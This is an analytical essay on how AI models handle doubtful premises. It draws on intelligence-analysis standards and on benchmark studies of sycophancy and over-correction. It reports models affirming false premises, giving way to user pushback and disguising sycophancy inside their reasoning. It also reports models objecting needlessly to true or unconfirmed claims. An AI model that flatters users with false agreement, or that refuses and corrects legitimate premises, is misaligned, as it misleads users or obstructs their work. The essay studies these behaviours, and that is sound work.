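The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns analysts about questions that contain their own answers. One of its examples is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which takes for granted that the weapons exist. Another is whether Taiwan's government will collapse when China launches rockets at it, which the primer calls assumption driven. A business question such as "Which of the customers we lost to the March price rise should we win back first?" has the same fault, because it assumes the price rise is why they left. The primer tells analysts to rephrase such questions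 before they start work. It also tells them to recheck their information periodically, to keep assumptions from "becoming fact over time".

### The rule in Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires US intelligence analysts to clearly separate the information they have from their assumptions and judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued the first version in 2007 and this one in 2015. The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", which is close to how philosophers describe supposing.

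| Kind of statement | What it is | In the manager's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | What the sources and data report | Bills rose in March, and customers left |
| Assumption | A supposition that frames or supports the argument | The price rise drove them away |
| Judgement | A conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions | Start with long-standing customers whose bills rose most |

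Analysts must state an assumption explicitly only when it is the linchpin of an argument or fills an important gap in the information. They must then explain how their judgements would be affected if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change those judgements. This rules out the reply that hedges every sentence, since only the assumption about the cause is a linchpin. Under a separate standard, analysts must not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of error, which counts against a reply that only disputes the premise.

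The supposing reply does fairly well by these rules. It states the assumption, says the list is wrong if the assumption is false, and proposes a test. But the directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations when the uncertainty is significant, and the reply doesn't name any. If the test shows that price was not the cause, the manager has no other explanation to investigate.

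The directive also defines probability terms. "Likely", for instance, means a 55 to 80% chance. Analysts may also report their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two. A model could therefore write that a discount is likely to work if price was the cause, then say in a separate sentence that it has no evidence about the cause.

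Agencies review finished documents against these standards, so the standards have to describe features a reader can find on the page. This makes them unusually easy to apply to language models. A developer could use them to grade a model's replies or to write example replies for fine-tuning.

### Three ways to question an assumption

The directive tells analysts what to put in a document, and structured techniques are meant to help them find it. In a key assumptions check, a group that includes outsiders lists every assumption behind an analysis. The group then criticises each assumption, sorts the list into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and revises it, according to IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*. The manager's list might include that price drove the customers away, that those who left over price would return for a discount, and that they are worth more than the discount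 costs. Company accounts may support the last of these. The other two are uncertain, and the plan fails if either is false. The manager's message mentions only one of them, so the check has already found an assumption that a label on the original claim would miss.

In what-if analysis, the analyst assumes that an event has happened and works backwards to how it could have come about. The analyst doesn't have to think the event probable. Huber (2025), writing for the US Army War College, applies the method to the use of carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. Huber argues that the exercise reduces bias by directing attention to the signs that would precede the event rather than to its consequences.

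The manager could assume that it is September and that the discounts have brought almost nobody back, then work out what might have caused this. The customers may have left after a service outage and still not trust the service, or they may have signed a year's contract with a rival. Each explanation gives the manager something to look for now, such as complaints about the outage or requests to transfer data to another company. This reasoning works backwards from the assumed outcome, whereas the proof about fixed contracts worked forwards from its assumption.

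Devil's advocacy assigns someone to build the strongest case against the favoured explanation, whether or not that person believes it. This takes more work than disputing the explanation, which only requires pointing out that nothing has shown price to be the cause. An advocate would have to argue, for example, that customers had accepted two earlier price increases without complaint and that cancellations began the day after the outage. But Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which the technique did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view under attack. Perhaps people feel they have done their duty once they have heard an assigned opponent. A model that added a token paragraph of objections to every reply could have the same effect on the manager.

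### Comparing explanations in a matrix

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the steps of Heuer's best-known technique. The analyst lists all the possible explanations, which should exclude one another, as the columns of a matrix, and all the relevant evidence as the rows. The analyst marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, then removes or gives less weight to evidence that does not help to distinguish between the explanations. The explanation with the least evidence *against* it ranks first, however much evidence the others have in their favour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result would hold if the assumptions changed, and lists future observations that would support or undermine it.

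Suppose that in March the subscription business raised its prices, its service went down for two days in some regions, and a cheaper rival launched. The company has four pieces of evidence, which the matrix marks C for consistent or I for inconsistent.

| Evidence | Price rise | Service outage | Rival's launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellations jumped in April | C | C | C |
| Customers on fixed contracts, whose price did not rise, left at the same rate as the rest | I | C | C |
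| Customers who never lost service left at the same rate as those who did | C | I | C |
| Many of those who left complained about the cost | C | I | C |
| **Pieces of evidence against** | **1** | **2** | **0** |

A manager who already blames the price rise will notice that three of the four rows fit that explanation, and may find the complaints about cost especially convincing. But customers would also complain about cost if a cheaper rival had just appeared, so the complaints count against the outage but don't help the manager choose between the price rise and the rival. Only the fixed-contract row helps with that choice. It favors the rival, and no other row counts against the rival.

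The jump in April fits all three explanations and tells the manager nothing about which is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why. For any two explanations,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one ÷ its probability under the other).

Suppose the manager initially thinks the price explanation is three times as likely as the rival, so the odds are 3 to 1. If the April jump had a probability of 0.8 under either explanation, the odds are then 3 × 0.8/0.8, which is still 3 to 1. If the fixed-contract result had a probability of 0.1 under the price explanation and 0.6 under the rival, the odds become 3 × 0.1/0.6, or 0.5, which makes the rival twice as likely as the price explanation.

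The calculation also shows two weaknesses in the matrix. Evidence is useless for choosing between explanations only if it is *equally* probable under each. If the April jump had been 0.9 probable under price and 0.6 under the rival, both cells would still contain a C, even though the jump would have raised the odds on price by half. The matrix also leaves out the starting odds. A manager with good reason to begin at 9 to 1 in favour of price would end at 1.5 to 1, still favouring price, but the matrix would still rank the rival first.

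Even so, the matrix shows where the conclusion is fragile. If the company had written to its fixed-contract customers to warn them that their price would rise on renewal, they would also have had a reason to leave. The I in the second row would then become a C, and the price rise would tie with the rival's launch as an explanation. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that the company sent no such letter, which somebody can check. The matrix also assumes that only one explanation is right, though they could both be right if the price rise sent customers looking for an alternative and the rival's launch gave them one.

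### Trials on human analysts

Dhami and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had on average about 14 months' experience. Half learned the competing-hypotheses method in a half-day session before the experiment, and the others received training only afterwards. All 50 worked on an invented problem in which a government has captured a man from a region with four tribes and wants to know which tribe he belongs to. The analysts received each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. The best answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%, followed by the largest tribe, the Dengo, with 31%.

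| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion would survive a change in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
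| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The smaller totals leave out analysts whose notes did not allow a judgement.)

The method made no detectable difference to accuracy (36% against 33%), and random guessing would have scored 25%. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. Trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence mattered, but few people in either group relied only on supporting evidence, so the untrained analysts had little of that bias to correct. Most of the trained group also ignored the population figures, as one would expect, since the matrix has no place for them.

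The most encouraging result for marking is the check on assumptions. Fifteen people tested their conclusion against a change in assumptions when a written instruction told them to, while only one did so unprompted. But nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, which would have misled a colleague who relied on the matrix to see how they had reasoned. A language model could mislead readers in the same way by labelling an assumption and then giving advice that takes it for granted.

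Other experiments also provide little evidence that the method reduces confirmation bias. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced the bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. Dhami and colleagues note that this experiment had 24 participants and that the professionals were less biased to begin with. A 2016 study by Martha Whitesmith, which ScienceGate summarises, used a disguised version of a real intelligence case. The method, as the UK government taught it to its analysts, had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision‐making* (2020), 191 law students could ask six of 24 questions about a criminal suspect. Those who had learned about the method and those given only general information about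 bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect.

Artner and colleagues looked at the techniques more broadly and found that none of the agencies they asked routinely measured whether the techniques worked. The few existing studies were old, and their results were mixed. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of finished intelligence reports. The minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest, although readers could not always follow the logic. Nobody had assigned the techniques at random, so more thorough analysts may simply have been more willing to use them.

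### How defenders answer the weak results

Defenders can point out that many participants never properly used the method. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The law students also failed to apply it properly. Dhami and colleagues reply that agencies depart from it as well. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook, for example, uses the same name for a different procedure, in which analysts score how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. They also think the analysts who used both kinds of evidence took the better approach, because they discarded less information. If professionals don't follow the steps after half a day of training, it matters little in practice how well the steps would work if followed, at least for people, though a language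 model may follow them more reliably.

Defenders of the method also rightly point out that laboratory puzzles are unlike real intelligence work, which involves teams, unreliable sources and months of argument. But Dhami and colleagues expected their problem to suit the method, because it supplied every hypothesis and all the evidence, and they see no reason why the method should do better on a less clear-cut one. There is little evidence on whether the method works better in teams. Dhami and colleagues describe one study in which nine groups of three students all used a collaborative version, and confirmation bias still appeared in every group.

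Heuer and the former CIA officer Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a known error in human thinking and seems to succeed. Face validity is a reason to test a technique, but it doesn't show that the technique works. They are more persuasive about what a test should measure. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that writing out scenarios made forecasts less accurate, they answered that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will occur.

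The same answer can be given for marking assumptions. If its purpose is to show readers what a conclusion depends on, the tribe experiment mostly measured something else. Dhami and colleagues mention a more relevant study, in which 20 students used software for the competing-hypotheses method, either in its ordinary form or with added prompts for the premises behind each conclusion. Those who received the prompts stated their assumptions more explicitly. The study was tiny, but it suggests that people reveal more of their assumptions when asked for them directly than when they fill in a matrix. The supposing reply needs only the direct question, which also takes much less time than the full techniques. Almost all the analysts who spoke to Artner and colleagues said that many of their coworkers find those techniques too time-consuming.

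### Giving the techniques to language models

A model can work through a long procedure in minutes, so time is less of an obstacle, but early results were poor. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation three exercises from analyst training and competitions. In each, the solver has to uncover a plot from dozens of reports. The researchers added a memory that stored evidence from the reports separately from hypotheses built on it. This helped the models pick out relevant reports, but their reasoning about the plot stayed superficial. Those models are now several generations old, and the researchers did not test the techniques that analysts use.

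Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did test them in *Before the Action*, on 15 much stronger models. They started from finished expert documents, including research papers, official accident reports and engineers' accounts of computer failures. One AI system removed the conclusions and kept the facts, and a second checked that the remaining text did not reveal the answer. Each tested model then received the facts and had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, each with supporting evidence or a plan for testing it. Of the 988 cases, 625 came from science and required a single hypothesis. The other 363 were investigations of accidents, computer failures and company finances, and allowed several.

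Every model did the task in two ways. It answered directly in one, and in the other it could choose from 12 techniques and run them in sequence, passing the written results of each to the next. The techniques included an assumptions check, what-if analysis, devil's advocacy and the competing-hypotheses matrix. A separate model then compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order swapped, and the researchers converted the verdicts into chess-style ratings. Human experts who judged 1,500 pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order overall, though agreement was much weaker in biomedicine.

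| Model | Rating without techniques | Change with techniques | Change in investigations | Change in science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | +88 | +144 | +33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1578 | +19 | +72 | −34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645 | +7 | +11 | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | +6 | +23 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | −44 | −34 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | −58 | −15 | −101 |

Across all 15 models, nine improved with the techniques and six got worse, and the average change was almost zero. In the investigations, 11 models improved and the average gain was about 25 points, while in science 12 got worse and the average loss was about the same size. The most likely reason is that most of the techniques produce alternatives, which are useful when an answer can include several hypotheses but may only distract a model that has to pick one. The manager's problem looks more like the investigations,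 so the techniques would probably help a typical model a little with it.

A model's baseline performance did not predict whether the techniques would help it (correlation −0.10). This result gives no reason to expect the stronger models released since then to benefit more or less. Anyone who wants to use the techniques would have to test them on the particular model.

Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' reasoning and found a recurring fault, which they call candidate compression. A model would generate several plausible explanations while applying the techniques, then leave most of them out of its final answer. This would defeat much of the purpose for the manager, since the model's reasoning might cover the outage and the rival while its reply mentions only the price rise.

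The benchmark does not measure whether a model keeps an assumption marked, because the task presents every answer as a set of hypotheses from the start and no model has to decide how to label a user's claim. The judge is instructed to favour claims whose strength matches the evidence, which should reward honest marking, but also to treat length that comes from hedging as a weakness. A short status mark on the one assumption that matters would satisfy both instructions.

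## The case for correcting a doubtful premise first

A status mark helps only if the reader notices it. Advocates of early correction doubt that readers will, so they want a model to challenge a false or unsupported premise before doing anything else with it. If a manager asks which customers to win back first among those who left because of the March price rise, they think the reply should open by pointing out that nobody has established why those customers left.

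Their main worry is that a detailed answer makes its premise more believable. A list that ranks 40 accounts by the size of their March increase looks like the product of an investigation, and the manager can't see that a list based on late deliveries would have looked just as thorough. The order of the reply also matters, because a manager who already has a usable list has little reason to read on. A caveat in the fourth paragraph mostly reaches people who would have been careful anyway.

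Many people who ask such questions also don't realise that they have assumed anything. Unlike someone who marks the claim with "suppose", they may never think to check it, and the model's reply may be the only prompt they get. A correction at the top adds only a sentence to read, and missing it could lead the company to waste a campaign.

This argument depends on models letting false premises pass and on readers missing corrections surrounded by other material. Researchers can test both claims.

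### Two or three lines in forty-seven

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests both claims. The researchers turned each multiple-choice exam question into one true statement and three false ones. They used 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba), which gave them 2,685 false statements.

The statements appear in three kinds of request. The first asks directly whether the statement is true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or resources related to it, and in the third, a professor asks for academic papers. The student and the professor never ask whether the statement is true, so the model has to point out the error unprompted. The direct question shows how often each model can recognise the errors. If a model pushes back less often on the other two requests, that suggests it has knowledge it does not use.

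This test labels individual phrases in each reply as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation, whereas most earlier tests give the whole reply a single label. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling. On a sample of 1,000 lines, its chance-corrected agreement with native speakers ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 across the languages, compared with 0.80 to 0.89 between two native speakers.

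Across seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65.3% of replies to the students and professors contained some pushback. The rest helped someone study a false claim without objecting to it. Typically, fewer than half of the replies with pushback contained an explicit refutation. Overall, 29.4% of replies mixed pushback with affirmation, as did 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and these mixed replies tended to affirm first. Models also objected less when the user attributed the claim to a textbook than to a friend. That is reasonable up to a point, since textbooks are usually more reliable, but not when the model can tell that the claim is false.

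The replies averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback. To test whether readers notice the pushback, the researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement from 1 to 5, read a model's reply, listed three search terms they would take from it, and rated the statement again. Each person saw five replies of one kind: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

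Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of final ratings, and German speakers in 43.8%. With indirect pushback, both figures were under 29%. Among Chinese speakers, the only replies that significantly changed ratings were those that affirmed the claim and then pushed back indirectly, which surprised the researchers.

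These results support correcting plainly more than correcting early, at least for English and German speakers. The experiment varied the wording of the pushback but did not compare the same correction at the top and bottom of a reply. It also did not compare detailed answers with brief ones, so it can't show that detail itself makes a premise more credible. It does show that someone can read a reply containing a correction and still miss the correction. Ordinary users may miss even more, since crowdworkers have a financial incentive to read carefully.

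The researchers also tried making each reply begin with "Wait a minute". This made the models object more often, and in English some objected as often as they did when asked directly. But some of the additional objections were to true statements.

### Keeping to a correction when the user disagrees

A user who has just been corrected may argue. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, which tests how long models resist pressure from users. One part uses 200 questions that contain false presuppositions. After the model's first answer, the user defends the mistake in four more messages, first asking for clarification, then restating the claim more confidently, offering an anecdote, and finally expressing disbelief. GPT-4o, given the false presupposition and its correction, judges whether each of the five answers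 still identifies the error.

The main score, Turn of Flip, is the average number of answers a model gives before its first failure. A model evidently scores 0 if it misses the error in its first answer, since some averages in the results are below 1, and 5 if it never fails. A model that failed on its first answer in one conversation, on its third answer in another and not at all in the last would score (0 + 2 + 5) / 3, or about 2.3.

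In another part of the test, the researchers told the model to defend an assigned side of a debate while the user kept disagreeing.

| Model | False presuppositions | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.21 | 4.85 |
| o3-mini | 2.98 | 4.97 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 4.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.92 | 4.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.90 | 4.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 | 2.44 |

Most of these models could hold a position when someone told them what it was. They did much worse when they had to find the mistake themselves, which suggests that failing to notice it is a large part of the problem. But the averages can't confirm this. A score of 3 could mean that a model gave way on the fourth answer every time, or that it missed 40% of the errors immediately and never wavered on the rest. The debate was also easier in one respect, because the user only repeated their disagreement and never offered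 an anecdote.

Alignment tuning is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In Hong and colleagues' tests on false presuppositions, the tuned model resisted the false premise for longer than its untuned counterpart in four of the six pairs. These results don't support their conclusion that alignment tuning makes models more sycophantic. Telling models not to be sycophantic made little difference to these scores. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how the test works than of how current products behave.

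### Problems with no answer

Contradictory mathematics problems are a cleaner test because they have no correct answer. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* builds them from iGSM, a generator of arithmetic word problems. In an invented example, Ana has five more apples than Ben, and Ben has twice as many as Ana. The equations give Ana minus five apples. A good reply points out that the conditions can't all hold, while a sycophantic one solves the problem as if it were sound.

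GPT-5.2, on its "High" reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36.03% of these problems. Excluding the problems beyond its competence raised the rate to 70.24%. The overall rate is lower because a model that can't follow a problem may fail in some other way, which doesn't show that it resisted the premise. If none of the sycophantic replies were to excluded problems, GPT-5.2 was competent on about 51% of the problems (36.03 / 70.24). Advocates of correction worry about a model that could have found the contradiction but answered as if there were none, and the higher figure better measures that behavior.

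*BrokenMath* (2025) applies the same idea to theorems. A language model turned problems from advanced 2025 competitions into false statements, which experts then reviewed. The benchmark has 504 problems and sorts replies into four categories, ranging from attempting to prove the false statement to disproving it. These categories are more informative than pass or fail because noticing that a theorem is false is easier than showing why. Sycophancy was widespread among the leading models of the time. *BrokenMath* also notes a practical burden, since expert mathematicians have to check flawed proofs by hand.

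These tests show that the advice to challenge a premise before working from it is ambiguous, because it could apply to the model's reasoning or only to its reply. People usually find a contradiction by assuming that the conditions hold and deriving something impossible, as with Ana's apples. A model that had to decide whether a premise was sound before reasoning from it would miss many faults. The advice makes more sense as a rule about the reply, since the model can then reason from the premise first and open its reply with what it found.

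Models that write out their reasoning have a chance to correct a doubtful premise before they answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compares models' answers with and without such reasoning and finds that it reduces sycophancy in most cases. But some answers that were unbiased without reasoning became sycophantic with it, and reasoning can also hide sycophancy behind a respectable argument for what the user wanted to hear. Claims that the prompt attributed to an expert swayed the models more than the user's own opinions did. The reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested still left at least a quarter of false presuppositions unchallenged, and earlier work that they cite found that even models trained to identify and refute false presuppositions struggle to do so reliably.

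A model may also learn to refuse a request without learning to correct its false premise. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that models wrote material that treated two names for the same drug as if they were different drugs. Tylenol and acetaminophen, for example, are a brand name and a generic name for the same painkiller. Some models learned to reject these requests but did not give the right reason. A test that counts refusals would score such a reply as a success, even though a patient who receives it may go on believing that the drugs are different and may take both.

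### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's published rules require models to correct a doubtful premise in some cases and mark it in others. The company's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, largely through examples of good and bad replies. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) says a model should generally argue for any side of a question on request. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should provide one and doesn't first have to say whether it agrees. It should also answer a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader, although in the approved reply it says near the start that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths.

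OpenAI takes a different approach to users who state a false belief as fact. In one example, a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts. OpenAI disapproves of replying that this "makes perfect sense" and asking whether it happens more on certain channels, which it describes as affirming and escalating an ungrounded belief. It approves of replying that the user seems to have noticed a strong link but that such patterns can be coincidences, then asking whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking about.

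That approved reply affirms first and then pushes back indirectly, a pattern that did not reliably change English and German speakers' minds in *Pushback in a Haystack*. OpenAI may still be right to recommend it here. The study used exam facts, which few people have a personal stake in, and a flat contradiction might end the conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality. The question about newscasters also gives the user a way to test the belief. But the reply would be a poor template for correcting ordinary factual errors, because this style often fails.

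OpenAI prefers a gentle tone for ordinary errors too. When a user says "So you know how the Earth is flat?", the approved reply gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up. The disapproved reply apologises, refuses to "endorse" the claim and calls it a misconception. If the user insists, the model should briefly say that scientists disagree, without arguing further. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites guidelines for educational writing that recommend blunter wording, such as "This is incorrect". A model can follow both sets of advice by stating the correction clearly and leaving out the apology and the lecture.

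OpenAI's closest example to the manager's message is the question "Why does Acme Company want to acquire XYZ Corporation?", which presupposes a plan that neither company has confirmed. The Spec rejects both a reply that simply explains why Acme wants to buy XYZ and one that says it's hard to know and all just speculation. The approved reply attributes some reasons to reports, suggests others that might apply, and says that neither company has confirmed anything. It answers the question while marking the plan as a hypothesis. The explicit statement that nothing is confirmed comes last, where advocates of correcting the premise first would least want it, though the opening words "There are reports suggesting" give some warning.

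The Spec generally advises models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It lets models say untrue things where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, including in fiction, role-play and counterfactual reasoning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. The wording of a request therefore matters. "Suppose the price rise drove them away" instructs the model to reason from the claim, but "the customers we lost to the price rise" contains no such instruction.

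According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises", so the company evidently thought its earlier guidance needed work. The Spec also partly describes behavior that OpenAI is still working toward, since the company said in March 2026 that its production models did not yet fully follow it. On the same day, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests to measure how closely models follow the Spec.

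### Premises that nobody should correct

Much good thinking starts from a false premise. The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by supposing that it equals a fraction in lowest terms. A model that corrected this first would state the conclusion before proving it, and would still have to write the proof. A novelist who asks how London would change if the Thames dried up knows that it hasn't. A teacher who asks what would happen if the Earth stopped turning wants the class to think about inertia, and correcting the premise would waste their time.

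Early-stage research raises a harder problem because nobody knows whether the premise is true. A biologist might ask which experiments would make sense if a particular gut bacterium triggers migraines. No paper confirms this, which is why the biologist wants to run experiments. Wang and colleagues found that fact-checking steps reject true claims when they can't confirm them, and nobody has yet confirmed a new hypothesis. A model that required support before proceeding would therefore be least useful for the most original research.

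Routine correction can also do harm in ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks contain far more false presuppositions than people's real questions do, which makes a model that readily objects look better than it is. If false assumptions were as common in everyday questions as in their hand-labelled sample, and a model objected at the rates they report for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, then in every 100 questions it would raise about 12 justified objections (93% of 13) and 58 unjustified ones (67% of 87). This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different sets of questions. But someone who received nearly five bad corrections for every good one would soon learn to skip them all, including the good ones at the top of a reply.

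Advocates of correction can accept most of this objection, because their argument is about people who don't know that their premise is doubtful. The novelist, the teacher, the mathematician and the biologist all know. But the objection does show that a model shouldn't challenge every premise it can't confirm, so advocates need some way to tell when a challenge is worth making.

### When to open with the premise's status

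One way to decide is to compare what an early warning would save with what it would cost. Let p be the probability that the premise is false. Let m be the probability that the user doesn't already know its status *and* would miss a mark placed later in the reply. Let L be the loss if the user acts on the premise and it is false. If c is the cost of the warning in time, attention and irritation, the model should open with the premise's status when

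p × m × L > c.

With the earlier figures for the manager's £20,000 campaign, p is 0.7 and the average loss when the premise is false is £16,000 (20,000 − 0.1 × 40,000). If the manager has an even chance of missing a later caveat, m is 0.5 and the expected saving is 0.7 × 0.5 × £16,000, or £5,600, which is well worth a one-sentence warning. The novelist's premise is certainly false, but a warning would save nothing because the novelist already knows the Thames is still there, so m is zero.

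A model will rarely have figures this precise, but it can often tell whether one of them is close to zero. The formula doesn't cover how to word the warning, which depends on whether the claim is known to be false or merely unverified. If it is known to be false, the model should say so plainly and explain why, since indirect pushback did so little for most readers in the crowdworker study. If it is unverified, the model should say that nobody has checked it, because calling it false would be another unsupported claim.

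| The claim | The user seems unaware of its status | The user already knows its status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known false, costly to act on | Refute it in the first sentence, explain why, and help with what the user needs instead | Reason from it, and mark the result in case someone else acts on it |
| Known false, little at stake | Correct it briefly, then answer if an answer still makes sense | Reason from it |
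| Unverified, costly to act on | Open by saying that it is unverified, answer on that condition, and suggest a check | Answer with a conditional: "if this is right, then..." |
| Unverified, little at stake | Answer with a single "if" | Answer |

The model's weakest information is usually about what the user knows. The word "suppose", or a request for a story or a proof, is good evidence that the user knows a claim is unproven. A confident tone is not good evidence, because people who are wrong often sound sure. Some people also phrase a sincere belief as a hypothetical because they are embarrassed by it. Someone who asks "Hypothetically, how would newscasters read a person's thoughts?" may be writing a thriller or may be afraid that newscasters are reading theirs. When the signs are unclear, the model should give more weight to the stakes, since a needless one-sentence correction would annoy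 the thriller writer much less than a detailed answer could harm the frightened person.

The manager's claim is unverified and costly to act on, and nothing in the message suggests that the manager knows it is a guess. So the reply should begin with something like "I can't confirm that price was the cause, so this list applies only if it was." The rest can match the reply that supposes the claim is true, including its list of customers and its test against fixed contracts.

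## The case that less sycophancy means less responsiveness

A developer who wants a model to say "I can't confirm that price was the cause" might train or instruct it to give less weight to what users tell it. Sceptics expect this to make the model less responsive to evidence too. If the manager who guessed that the price rise was the cause comes back with the fixed-contract comparison, a model that has learned to discount the manager's guesses may also discount this data.

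Shapira and colleagues develop this argument in detail. They think a common explanation of factual sycophancy, that the model is seeking the approval that training rewards, puts too much emphasis on the user. On their account, the model treats the user's statement as another piece of information in the conversation and gives it more weight than its evidence deserves. The same process lets a model accept a good correction, so anything that weakens the process may reduce both sycophancy and responsiveness to good corrections.

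### The same wrong answer from different sources

Researchers tested four commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice exam questions that each model had answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. If models were mainly seeking the user's approval, the sentence should have been most persuasive when presented as the user's own opinion.

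A user saying "I believe the answer is C" swayed the models far less often than the same claim from a professor or a standard textbook. The user had more influence than an unnamed acquaintance, so it matters somewhat whose opinion it is. The models also gave a lot of weight to the result of a lookup tool they had called themselves. But when the user merely reported that a tool had returned C, most models were swayed nearly as often, although anyone can type that sentence. A manager who writes "our survey shows it was price" would probably sway them about as often, whether or not there was a survey.

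The researchers next told the models that the source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as the figure rose. In another test, the user backed one wrong option and an outside source backed a different one. Models that changed their answer tended to side with whichever looked more trustworthy, which was usually the source, often by a wide margin.

Finally, the researchers told the models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. To check that the models hadn't ignored the instruction, the researchers also asked them who would receive the answer and offered them a side bet that paid only if the user received it. The models understood who would receive the answer and used that information when betting.

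This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please whoever was watching, but weaker evidence about where the habit came from. Training that rewards agreement could leave a model deferential even when no user is present, just as people keep habits after the reward is gone.

### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

Shapira and colleagues then asked whether models that defer less to users also defer less to better sources. For this comparison, the model had originally answered half the questions wrong, and on those the user or source backed the right answer.

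| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far better on a test that measures only sycophancy, but it also rejected input from experts, textbooks and tools nearly three-quarters of the time.

These figures don't show which model behaved better, because each one averages over right and wrong suggestions. Opus 5's 27% could mean that it accepted 54% of the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones, which would be very good, or 27% of each, which would be poor. Sonnet 5's 98% is less ambiguous. Even if it accepted every correct suggestion from a credible source, it must also have accepted 96% of the wrong ones.

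By Shapira and colleagues' standard, those switches aren't automatically mistakes, since a textbook is good support. Whether it is enough support depends on how sure the model already was. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other options. The source is 81 times as likely to name B when B is right as when A is right (0.9 against 0.1/9). If the model began with 90% on A and 5% on B, Bayes' rule makes the new odds on B 81 × 5/90, or 4.5 to 1, and the model should switch. If it began with 98% on A and 1% on B, the odds are 81 × 1/98, or about 0.8 to 1, and it should keep its answer. Perhaps Opus 5 was surer of its answers than Sonnet 5, and perhaps it had good reason to be.

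Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in confidence could produce the pattern across models, so they also compared each model with and without measures to reduce sycophancy. They added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. These measures reduced sycophancy, but they also made the models follow credible sources less often. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

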